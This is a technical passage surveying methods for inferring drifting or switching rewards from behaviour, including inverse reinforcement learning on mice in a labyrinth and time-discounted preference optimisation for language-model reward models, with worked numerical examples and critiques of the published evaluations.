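All of these methods attribute the whole change in behaviour to learning. Even if the film viewer's taste changed halfway through, they would search for one reward that explained her move from comedies to thrillers. If she is learning, though, her choices should follow a distinctive pattern, changing after surprising outcomes and changing less as she gains experience. An observer can look for this pattern only if the record includes the outcome of each choice.

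### Rewards with a memory

A person may also be responding to an earlier event that the observer's description of the situation leaves out. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must reach a charging station without getting wet. The robot goes straight to the charger unless it has been through water, in which case it fetches a towel first. An observer who records only the robot's position sees it leave the same square in different directions on different days, and might conclude that its goal had changed.

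Topper and colleagues represent such a reward with a *reward machine*, which tracks a few facts about the past and assigns rewards based on them. Combining the machine's memory with the robot's position gives an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. They infer the machine by proposing random changes to it and favouring those that make the observed behaviour more probable.

In a second test, an agent had to fetch coffee and carry it to an office without bumping into the decorations. The demonstrator made occasional mistakes and earned an average reward of 0.55, while a policy trained on the inferred machine earned 0.68. In earlier work by Memarian and colleagues, standard IRL without memory did poorly on similar tasks, and the resulting behaviour often earned no reward. However, Topper and colleagues told their program how many memory states the machine had and which reward values were possible.

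Without limits of this kind, memory could explain any change in behaviour. If the machine can count days, "salad until March, burgers afterwards" is a single fixed reward. Carroll and colleagues' proof that a fixed reward can always replace a changing one relies on the same freedom. History is a useful explanation only when the relevant events can recur. The robot will fetch the towel again the next time it gets wet, but the switch from salad to burgers in March happens only once.

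### Preferences that reverse as the date approaches

Suppose a woman values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0 someone offers her 10 on day 5 or 16 on day 8. The smaller reward is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the larger is worth 16/9, or 1.78, so she prefers to wait for the larger. The two are equal on day 1, and from day 2 onwards she prefers the smaller. On day 5 she takes the 10, because it is available at once and worth 10, while the larger reward is three days away and worth 16/4 = 4. Her preference changes even though the rewards and her rule for valuing them stay the same.

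This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which many behavioural scientists think describes people better than a constant discount factor. With a constant γ, the larger reward is always worth 1.6γ³ times as much as the smaller one while both are in the future, so the preference cannot reverse. An IRL method that assumes a constant γ can therefore only fit the reversal as noise or as a change in the reward.

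Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. They also use the example of a gym to show that people with the same discounting may deal with these reversals differently. Joining the gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

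A *resolute* person joins a gym and sticks to the plan to exercise. A *naïve* person joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and never joins. An observer who sees someone pay for a gym and not use it could therefore explain the behaviour by naïvety, without assuming that what the person wants has changed. The resolute person may also act differently in the same state at different times, because she still judges everything from the standpoint of the day she made her plan.

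An inferred reward can mislead a planner even when we know how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of all three types in tasks of limited length, and asked whether the inferred reward could guide a planner with a constant γ. They found that in almost any environment, whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces exactly the same observed behaviour but a different optimal policy for that planner. The only possible exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, compared with an immediate one. That weight is one half for the woman choosing between 10 and 16, so an assistant that planned for her with γ = 0.9 could choose wrongly even with unlimited data and a correct model of her impatience.

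The proof does not establish how often this would happen in practice, but it implies that the discounting rule affects both whether a change in behaviour looks like a change of objective and what a system should do with the inferred reward.

### A different crowd of raters

Reward models usually pool comparisons from many people, and the group of people changes over time. For example, two groups of raters might compare a detailed answer with a brief one. If the detailed answer's reward is 1 higher than the brief one's for the first group and 1 lower for the second, the first group picks the detailed answer 73 per cent of the time and the second group picks it 27 per cent of the time.

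If the first group supplies 80 per cent of the comparisons, the detailed answer wins 64 per cent of them, and a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of +0.57. If the developer later hires elsewhere and the first group's share falls to 20 per cent, the gap becomes −0.57, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Dropout can also change who is in the sample. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,410 people took part, but only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions and only 132 completed all five. If people who stay weigh the cases differently from people who drop out, comparing everyone's first answers with the remaining participants' last answers would show a shift even if nobody's views had changed. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by measuring change within each person. A developer can do the same only if the dataset records who made each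 comparison and when.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Even when the same raters are asked the same question again, some of their judgements will change by chance. In *test–retest* studies, people judge the same items again after a delay. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 59 per cent. The researchers considered these slight preferences too unreliable and left them out when testing their models.

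A third of the preferences can change within three days even if the reward is constant. Someone who picks her favourite of two answers with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the rate observed. The match is only rough, since the raters could also call two answers about the same. With only 75 comparisons, the 68 per cent also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and more if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others.

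People can be more consistent when the question depends less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They gave identical ratings in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. Because these ratings are not preferences, they cannot serve as a benchmark for reward models, but they suggest that part of the inconsistency in preference ratings comes from what researchers ask rather than from careless raters.

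Keswani and colleagues have the most data. Comparing each person's answers to the repeated cases with the models fitted to each session helps to separate noise from change. Of the 404 participants, 55 were inconsistent on the repeated cases but had relatively stable models, as random error around a constant reward would produce. Another 153 were unstable on both measures. These labels are relative because the researchers split the participants at the median, which would label half of them unstable on each measure even if nobody had changed.

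The predictions give better evidence. Models fitted to individual people's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Constant noise could explain that difference, but it should not make the error rate rise with the number of questions since training, as it did for the unstable group in three of the four tests. Across all participants, however, the correlation between time and agreement among the session models was only −0.12, so any common drift over these two weeks was weak.

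Even a real trend can have more than one explanation. Many of the stable participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that a record of choices is not enough to tell them apart.

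Fatigue can also make choices more random, which the Boltzmann formula represents as a higher temperature. If the share of times a rater chooses one answer over another falls from 73 to 62 per cent, the gap between the rewards she assigns them may have halved, or her temperature may have doubled. If the share falls from 73 to 27 per cent, a higher temperature cannot be the reason, because extra randomness moves choices towards 50 per cent but never past it.

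### Observations that separate the causes

Most of these explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a researcher changed one circumstance and kept the others the same.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| An approaching deadline | The old behaviour returns when the person gets a new deadline |
| Learning | Choices shift after surprising outcomes, and telling the person those outcomes in advance has the same effect |
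| Dependence on history | Recreating the earlier events brings back the earlier choice |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The person still prefers the larger reward when both dates are again far off |
| A new mix of raters | People who answered at both dates have not changed |
| Random error | Answers to the same question vary as much within an hour as over several months |

The case for a changed reward is strongest when a person's usual choice reverses and stays reversed while her options, information and delays remain the same. Researchers should also ask her why she switched. If she now avoids eggs because of something she read about cholesterol, her beliefs have changed, but her goal may not have. Her explanation could be wrong or incomplete, but it provides evidence beyond the choices themselves.

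Such tests need a lot of repetition. If a rater's chance of choosing an answer falls from 80 to 60 per cent, a researcher needs about 80 independent judgments at each date to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A rater who judges the same pair 80 times will remember it, so the judgments won't be independent. The researcher can instead use many similar pairs, though these may differ in ways that matter to the rater, or combine judgments from many people. But if half of those people have come to like the answer more and the other half less, the average may not change.

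## Recovering rewards that drift or switch from behaviour

Many sequences of rewards can fit the same behaviour, so every method for recovering changing rewards adds an assumption about how they change. Some methods assume that rewards drift smoothly. Others assume that the agent switches among a few fixed goals, perhaps in response to what has happened to it, or that it switches as rarely as its behaviour allows.

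Much of this work comes from neuroscience, because animals can't tell researchers what they want, and their goals change as they drink, get tired or become curious.

### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal has a small number of *goal maps*, each of which gives every place a fixed reward. A water map, for instance, has a high reward at the water and little elsewhere. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps, and each weight follows a random walk:

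r_t(s) = w₁,t·u₁(s) + w₂,t·u₂(s) + …
w_k,t = w_k,t−1 + ε

Here u_k is a map, w_k,t is its weight at time t, and ε is noise from a bell curve centred on zero. If the variance of ε is small, large jumps are unlikely and the weights drift. Using a few maps also leaves far fewer unknowns to estimate. In a maze with 127 places and 20 time steps, an unrestricted reward has 2,540 values, while two maps and their weights have 294.

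Dynamic IRL also assumes that the animal plans according to the soft equations of maximum-entropy IRL, as if its current weights will last for ever. This removes much of the ambiguity, because a future change of reward can no longer explain a present action. But if a mouse heads home early because it expects to get tired, it will look as if it is already tired.

The program starts with random maps and weights, then alternates between two steps until the fit settles. In the first step, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded actions more probable, with a penalty on large values. In the second, it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty on sudden jumps. The researchers choose the number of maps, the discount factor and the variance of the random walk that best predict trajectories left out of the fit.

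Ashwood and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid with a home and a water source. Over 50 steps, the weight on the water map fell and the weight on the home map rose. From 160 trajectories, the method accurately recovered both maps and both sets of weights, after a correction for differences that no data could distinguish, such as doubling a map and halving its weights, which leaves the reward unchanged. Three maps predicted the other 40 trajectories as well as two did, so prediction alone did not reveal the true number of maps. The simulated agent satisfied every assumption of the method, so the test shows that the fitting works but not that real animals behave this way.

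All trajectories fitted together share the same weights, so the tenth second of one trip must have the same mixture of goals as the tenth second of every other. This restricts the method to trips that unfold in a similar way.

### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaces the drifting mixture with a *hidden Markov model*. At each step, the animal pursues one of a few goals, each with its own fixed reward, and the probability of its next goal depends only on its current one. The goals are hidden because the observer sees only the actions.

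*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) can be used when the observer knows neither the rewards nor which goal was active at each moment. It starts with a guess at the rewards and uses the observed actions to estimate which goal was active when. It then fits a reward to each goal with ordinary IRL, and repeats the two steps.

Suppose a mouse passes three junctions where one way leads to water and the other leads home. It turns towards the water once and then towards home twice. The current guess is that it turns towards the water 90 per cent of the time when it wants water and 20 per cent of the time when it wants to go home. It is equally likely to start with either goal, and it changes goal between junctions 10 per cent of the time. One pass of EM then goes as follows:

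1. Work forwards through the record. After the first turn, the probability that the mouse wants water is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. The two turns towards home lower this to 28 and then 6 per cent.
2. Work backwards to include the later evidence. The turns towards home also cast doubt on the first turn, so the probabilities of the water goal at the three junctions become 39, 8 and 6 per cent.
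3. Update the switching probabilities. The expected number of switches from water to home is 0.34, out of an expected 0.47 occasions when the mouse wanted water and had another junction to come. The new probability of switching from water to home is therefore 74 per cent, and the new probability of starting with the water goal is 39 per cent.
4. Refit the reward for each goal, giving each turn a weight equal to its probability. The first turn counts as 0.39 of an observation about the water goal and 0.61 of one about the home goal.

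A real fit averages over hundreds of trajectories and repeats the pass until the probability of the recorded behaviour stops rising. For the last step, Zhu and colleagues solve a set of linear equations for each reward instead of adjusting it gradually.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a grid where an agent heads for a destination but may give up when it runs into a barrier. The hidden Markov version predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as possible, while dynamic IRL did much worse, even when they allowed its weights to change faster. The comparison isn't a clean test of switching against drifting, because their method also beat dynamic IRL when there was only one goal and no switching was possible. They attribute this to how their method solves for the reward.

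### Switches that depend on the past

In a simple Markov chain, the probability of switching goals depends only on the current goal. The chain therefore gives the same probability to a mouse that has just had a drink and one still on its way to the water, even though the first is more likely to change its goal.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) present SWIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. The probability of switching now depends on the animal's location as well as its goal, and the reward can depend on the last few places the animal visited. They fit the model with the same kind of EM.

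Ke and colleagues tested the full model on a simulated agent that alternated between home and a water source, which gave a reward only once per visit. They compared it with versions that lacked one or both of the changes. Only the full model recovered the rewards accurately, and only versions with location-dependent switching reliably identified which goal the agent was following. The full model still gave reasonable results when the researchers scrambled up to 30 per cent of the states and actions in the training data.

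Adding history to the state is expensive. Remembering two positions in a 127-place maze turns 127 possible states into 16,129. In May 2026, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced this explicit record with a recurrent neural network, which reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary. The method, PRISM, uses the network's output f_k as the initial probability of goal k. It then checks how well each goal explains the action:

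P(goal k at step t) = f_k·π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σⱼ f_j·π_j(a_t | s_t)

Here π_k is the policy for goal k. In the rest of the pass, the program trains the network to reproduce these probabilities, with an optional penalty on rapid switching, and uses them to weight the actions when it refits each reward. PRISM needs no backward pass because the model treats the goals at different steps as independent given the network's output.

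Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on an agent with a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier the agent met raised its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90 per cent, so its switching depended on all the barriers it had met since it last changed goal. PRISM predicted the agent slightly better than the hidden Markov method did. For the policy of giving up, PRISM's error was 5.60 (zero is perfect) and the hidden Markov method's was 6.12, each with a spread of about 0.4. For the policy of carrying on, PRISM's error was 2.40, slightly higher than the 2.06 of a model with only one goal.

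### The fewest switches that fit

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward sequence with the fewest switches that still explains the policy. They don't need to choose a number of goals or a speed of drift. Their agent knows its future rewards and plans for them, unlike the mouse in dynamic IRL.

A simple backward search provably finds the fewest switches without checking every combination of dates. It starts at the last step and finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. It places a switch at the beginning of that stretch and repeats from there.

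No other solution can have an earlier last switch, because one reward would then have to cover a longer stretch than any single reward can. The same reasoning applies to each switch before it, so no solution can have fewer switches. If several sets of switch dates tie, the search returns the earliest set.

The search also has to pick one of the many rewards that fit the later stretch, and this choice affects the value of reaching that stretch. A bad choice doesn't force an extra switch earlier on, because the program can compensate by adding the same potential to the values at every step of the earlier stretch. This changes the earlier reward only by potential shaping, which is the same at each step, so a constant reward stays constant.

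The search is exact only if the program knows the policy exactly. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent on a five-by-five grid whose reward changed five times in 50 steps, and estimated its policy from samples of different sizes:

| Simulated trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

No animal experiment could supply eight million trajectories. With less data, the program allows for larger errors in the measured frequencies, so a history with fewer changes fits the data. It therefore tends to miss real switches rather than report false ones.

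Shehab and colleagues also developed a version that minimises the number of goal maps instead of the number of switches. They learned rewards on an open grid, then used them to plan on a grid with blocked passages. The resulting policy predicted the true agent's behaviour almost as well as a policy based on the true reward, with log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.250. Dynamic IRL scored −1.355, worse than a single fixed reward at −1.324. However, the fixed-reward method was given the true goal maps, and dynamic IRL could not handle as many demonstrations as the new method.

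### Following a reward as it moves

The methods above analyse complete recordings and use later actions to interpret earlier ones. An assistant responding to someone in real time can use only the actions it has seen so far. In the mouse example, it would give the water goal a probability of 28 per cent after the second turn, but including the later actions lowers this to 8 per cent.

A simple way to track a drifting reward is to adjust the estimate a little after every choice and never stop. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B, and θ is the estimated reward of A minus that of B. After each choice, the learner updates

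θ ← θ + ρ·(x − p)

where x is 1 if she chose A and 0 if she chose B, p is the probability the learner had given to A, and ρ is the *step size*. This is the gradient step of maximum-entropy IRL, applied to one choice at a time.

When the step size ρ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the estimate converges on a fixed reward but eventually becomes too slow to follow a change. With a constant ρ, the estimate keeps following the reward, but it also keeps reacting to chance variation in her choices. Even if the true difference stays at 1, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √(ρ/2), which is 0.22 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.07 for ρ = 0.01. After a small sudden change, the estimate needs about 50 choices to close most of the gap with ρ = 0.1, and about 500 with ρ = 0.01.

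If the true difference instead drifts by 0.001 per choice, the estimate lags about 0.05 behind with the larger step size and 0.5 behind with the smaller one. Combining lag and noise gives typical errors of about 0.23 and 0.51. The best step size is about 0.05, with an error of 0.19, but the learner can't find it without knowing how fast the reward drifts. In a task with many steps, the learner must also update its plan each time the estimate changes, which takes far more computation.

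Inferring switching goals online requires a different method, one that updates the probability of each goal as actions arrive. Sheng and colleagues tried a version of PRISM suited to this, in which the probability of each goal depends on the previous goal and the previous observation. In preliminary experiments, its log-likelihood was similar to the original's, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

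### Seven hours in a labyrinth

Dynamic IRL, the hidden Markov method, SWIRL and PRISM all used data from the experiment reported in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, a 2021 paper by Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues. Mice roamed a branching maze of 127 places in the dark for seven hours. Ten of them were thirsty and could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not thirsty, and their maze had no water port. The thirsty mice learned the route to the water, which required six correct three-way decisions, after about ten successes. Exploration still took up 90 per cent of the time in the maze, and continued long after the mice knew the route.

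| Method | Data from thirsty mice | Goals found |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 200 similar trips | Water, home |
| Hidden Markov goals | 200 trips | Water, home |
| SWIRL | 238 stretches of 500 moves | Water, home, exploring |
| PRISM | The same 238 stretches | Water, home, exploring |

For dynamic IRL, Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to pick out trips with a similar course. They kept 200, less than a fifth of the thirsty mice's trips, which contained about 4,000 decisions. The water port was the most rewarding place for about the first six seconds, and then home was. Zhu and colleagues found the same order, and estimated that a mouse that had turned for home seldom went back to looking for water. For the mice that weren't thirsty, both teams found two goals, exploring and going home.

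SWIRL handled about 119,000 moves with no such selection. Its segments made sense because visits to the port came near the end of stretches it labelled as water-seeking. The simpler versions labelled many stretches as water-seeking that included no visit to the port.

Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms averaged over moves, the typical probability given to the mouse's actual move was 52 per cent under PRISM and 48 per cent under SWIRL. PRISM appears slightly better, but the two scores may not measure the same thing.

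Ke and colleagues compute SWIRL's score from the forward pass, so the model predicts each move using only what came before it. But PRISM's network takes the current place and action as input, and that action is the move the model is supposed to predict. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for PRISM's held-out score, but if they weight each goal's prediction by the network's output for the same step, the prediction uses the move it is being tested on.

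The effect could be large. Suppose an animal has no goals and turns left or right at random. No model that predicts its turns in advance can average a score above −0.69. But suppose PRISM has two goals, one that favours left 90 per cent of the time and one that does the same for right. A network that receives each turn as input can pick the matching goal every time, which raises the score to −0.11.

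The leak probably does less damage in the labyrinth, because there Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid switching, which makes the network less likely to switch just to fit a single move. Their online version, which relies on earlier observations, also did about as well in preliminary tests, although they don't say on which data. But even a modest leak could account for a gap of 0.08. The comparison also used a version of SWIRL with a memory of only two positions, although Ke and colleagues had already found that a memory of three or four predicted the mice better. The published scores therefore don't establish that PRISM predicts the mice better than SWIRL. Scoring PRISM with a network that receives only earlier actions would determine whether it does.

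### Smooth or sudden?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the labyrinth data that animals' goals change in steps rather than smoothly. They also cite Ashwood and others (2022), who found that mice alternate between discrete strategies when judging what they see.

However, their comparison with dynamic IRL changes too many things at once to support this conclusion. The two methods solve for the reward differently, which mattered on the grid even with a single goal. The hidden Markov method also lets each trip switch at its own moment, while dynamic IRL gives all trips the same weights at each second. Suppose every mouse switches abruptly from water to home, but at a random moment in the first 20 seconds. The share of mice seeking water then declines in a straight line, and dynamic IRL can recover only that smooth average. A drifting model that gave each trip its own weights might have done much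 better.

Goals may also change gradually. Thirst and tiredness build up slowly, and a mouse could want water and home at the same time. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped create SWIRL, argue that cutting behaviour into discrete units oversimplifies it. They model behaviour as a continuously changing mixture of basic patterns and tested this on several tasks, including a labyrinth. These patterns describe how animals move, though, so the mixture could change smoothly even if the animal's goal changed abruptly.

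Whether rewards drift or switch may depend on the timescale. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) presented a framework that allows both. In mice hunting crickets, it identified a few objectives that the animals switched between during a single hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed gradually as the animals gained experience. In both cases, the models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that shared key features with the animals' own.

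This fits the everyday observation that someone can switch from working to eating in a moment, while her taste in food changes over years. But the mice in the labyrinth were still learning what the cues meant, and Giles and Chan's simulations suggest that such learning can be mistaken for a change in what an agent wants.

### Why good prediction does not make a goal real

A model with several goals can predict better than a model with one just because it is more flexible. PRISM's held-out score in the labyrinth rises from −0.87 with one goal to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and exploration accounts for the rest. In the robot data described below, the score was still rising at six goals, but with five or more the segments were too short to interpret. When Ke and colleagues added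 a fourth goal to SWIRL, the model mostly split exploration into two similar goals.

A model can also infer an extra goal because its description of the situation leaves something out. After a mouse drinks, the port in the labyrinth gives no water for 90 seconds, but none of these models includes that timer. A mouse that wants only water should still leave the empty port and come back later. SWIRL attributes the departure to a goal of exploring, under which a mouse at the port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. The mouse may well be exploring, but a constant desire for water and some sense of time would also explain why it leaves.

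Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough, the water moved to the other spout. The method found three "intentions". Under the first, which they called exploitation, the mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and it chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. It chose correctly 64 per cent of the time under the second, called disengaged, and 56 per cent under the third, called exploration. A thirsty mouse presumably wanted water throughout. Its beliefs about the spouts or its level of attention may have changed instead, but the method can represent either change only as a new reward.

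The robot demonstrations raise a similar problem. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Without any labels, PRISM divided the recordings into four phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These phases are recognisable and consistent across objects and settings. But the operator probably had one aim throughout, such as moving a cup to a shelf, and grasping was only a means to it, like hitting the targets in CoastRunners.

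Evidence other than behaviour can help check the recovered rewards. Ke and colleagues analysed data from mice wandering in an empty arena while researchers recorded their dopamine levels. Two of the five recovered reward maps correlated with changes in dopamine, at 0.40 and 0.48, though the model had not used the dopamine data. This is encouraging, but the correlations are moderate, and Ke and colleagues highlight only the two maps where they were relatively high.

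Experiments that change an animal's needs could provide stronger evidence. Dynamic IRL found a water goal only in the thirsty mice, but only those mice had a water port, so the comparison can't separate the effect of thirst from that of having somewhere to drink. A better test would be to give a mouse a drink before it enters the same maze. If the inferred water goal reflects thirst, the mouse should pursue it less often from the start.

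### From mazes to people

These methods all work best on small problems with a lot of repetition. The simulated grids have 25 squares, the labyrinth has 127 places, and the empty arena has only nine types of behaviour. Dynamic IRL learns a separate value for every place in each map and, according to Ashwood and colleagues, needs over a hundred trajectories. To apply PRISM to the robot videos, Sheng and colleagues sorted the images into 2,048 groups and the movements into 32, which discards the fine detail that skilled handling depends on.

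The only human behaviour in these tests is in the robot data, where each recording is a short manipulation task. None of these studies recovered the changing objectives of people in daily life or of chatbot users. The program can compare a mouse's trips because the mouse repeats similar ones many times in a night. A person may change career once in twenty years, and by then her situation will also have changed in ways the model doesn't represent.

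Ashwood and colleagues suggest applying dynamic IRL to the allocation of donated organs, where doctors' policies have varied over time. This is a more promising human case because hospitals make many similar decisions and record them. But a change in who receives organs could reflect better medical knowledge or different patients, even if the doctors' goals stayed the same.

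## Training on dated feedback by discounting old comparisons

People's preferences may take months to change, and developers of reward models often collect comparisons over periods that long. They can date each comparison, and the simplest way to use the dates is to give older comparisons less weight.

Suppose raters compare a detailed answer with a brief one every week for 100 weeks. The detailed answer's reward is 1 point higher for the first 80 weeks and 1 point lower for the last 20, so it wins 73 per cent of comparisons in the first period and 27 per cent in the second. Pooling the two periods has the same effect as pooling the two groups of raters in the earlier example. An ordinary fit gives a reward gap (detailed minus brief) of +0.57, although raters now prefer the brief answer. Even if their preferences never changed again, the fitted gap would stay positive for another 60 weeks.

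The weight of a comparison is multiplied by the forgetting factor, λ, for each week of its age. With λ = 0.95, a comparison made 20 weeks before the latest one counts 36 per cent as much, and one made 80 weeks before counts less than 2 per cent. The table shows the fit at the end of week 100, when the true gap is −1. The effective sample is the number of equally weighted weeks that would give the same precision. The last column assumes one comparison a week.

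| Forgetting factor λ | Fitted gap | Effective sample | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | +0.57 | 100 weeks | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | −0.27 | 39 weeks | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.73 | 19 weeks | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | −0.97 | 9 weeks | 0.74 |

Faster forgetting brings the fitted gap closer to the truth but leaves less data to average over. Of these four values, 0.9 has the smallest combined error. With 20 comparisons a week, chance matters less and 0.8 does better.

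### A reward that depends on the date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought this kind of weighting to language models. They start from the *dynamic Bradley–Terry model*, in which the reward depends on the time t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

Here σ is again the logistic function. Statisticians had earlier used models of this kind for sports tournaments. Son and colleagues estimate only the reward at the present time, T, not its whole history. They treat every old comparison as less reliable evidence about the current reward.

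Their method, *non-stationary DPO*, applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Each comparison i has a date tᵢ, and the loss is

L(π) = −Σᵢ λ^(T−1−tᵢ) · log σ(η·log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − η·log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The only change from ordinary DPO is the power of λ at the front, which equals 1 when λ = 1. This weight multiplies each pair's usual influence on training. With λ = 0.95, a 40-week-old pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 2 points has about as much influence as a new pair that it ranks correctly by 2 points.

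The reference model π_ref stays fixed, so the penalty for moving away from it may hold the policy close to outdated behaviour. *ATLAS* (2026) analyses this problem in a simplified setting with a finite set of options and drifting linear rewards. Regularly refreshing the reference makes the average loss per round shrink over time, while keeping it fixed can prevent the loss from ever shrinking. The proof omits much of real language-model training, including the check for whether to accept each new reference.

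### Learning error, tracking error and the variation budget

Son and colleagues split the error in the estimated reward into two parts. *Learning error* comes from the limited number of noisy choices. *Tracking error* arises because old choices reflect an old reward. In the example with λ = 0.95, the tracking error is 0.73 (the distance from −0.27 to −1) and the learning error is typically 0.29.

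To limit the tracking error, one has to limit how much the reward can change. Son and colleagues describe the reward by a list of d weights, θ, and assume a *variation budget* B:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

Each term is the distance the weights move in one time step. One large jump may use up the budget, or many small steps may. A reward that moves away and then returns uses it in both directions. The recommended forgetting factor is

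λ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

so a larger budget calls for faster forgetting.

In the artificial test, the reward has eight weights and the record has 100 time steps. The weights stay at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for 33 steps, rotate gradually to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) over the next 33, and stay there. They travel a quarter of the way round a circle of radius 2, a distance of about 3.14. The formula gives λ = 1 − √(3.14/800), or about 0.94. Discounting with this value puts 89 per cent of the total weight on the last 34 steps, when the reward was already close to or at its final value. Every discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80 per cent, so the recommended value is reasonable, but the test doesn't show that it is the best.

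For a policy trained this way, Son and colleagues derive a bound on how much expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for today. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is of order

d·√B·n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. Without drift, standard bounds shrink as n^(−1/2). Halving the loss bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data with drift, but only four times as much without it.

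But the bound cannot hold for every path within the budget. Suppose the detailed answer is better throughout the record, and the preference reverses when the policy goes into use. The reversal uses a fixed budget, but every comparison now favors the wrong answer, and a longer record only makes the learner more confident in it. One step of the proof works if the changes come early or are spread evenly over the record, but not if a large change comes near the end.

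Steady drift also weakens the guarantee. The analysis assumes a limited number of comparisons per time step, so more data means a longer record. If people's tastes keep changing at the same rate, the budget grows in proportion to the record's length, and the bound no longer shrinks as data is added. Keeping more years of comparisons would not help in that case, though collecting more each week would.

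The formula for λ also requires the budget B, which Son and colleagues assume is known. The square root makes errors in B matter fairly little, so a budget four times too large would lower the factor in their test only from 0.94 to 0.87. But the formula also depends on arbitrary units. If a programmer doubles every feature value, the weights and the budget halve, and the recommended factor rises even though people's preferences are the same. A developer would do better to try several factors and keep the one that best predicts the newest comparisons, though this requires holding some of those comparisons back from training.

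### Windows, restarts and change-point detection

A *sliding window* gives full weight to the last w time steps and none to anything earlier. In the example of the detailed and brief answers, a window of 20 weeks gives the right gap on average, with a typical random error of 0.50. This is about as good as discounting with λ = 0.9. But a window of 40 weeks contains equal amounts of both preferences, so it gives a gap of zero.

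In Son and colleagues' artificial test, a window of 33 steps worked best because it covered only the final, stable period. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting comparisons. A window of 10 steps reached a similar final accuracy but trained more slowly. Discounting matched the best window's accuracy in fewer training steps and was less sensitive to its setting.

A *restart* discards all the data at fixed intervals. If the learner in the example restarts every 50 weeks, just before the second restart it has 30 weeks of data from the old preference and 20 from the new, and still gets the sign wrong. Just after the restart, it has no data.

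Each of these methods discounts old comparisons on a schedule, whether or not preferences have changed. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, contrast them with methods that discard old data only when they detect a change. In a *duelling bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes which one a person prefers. Unlike a developer with a finished dataset, this learner can ask about the same pair again to see whether the answer has changed.

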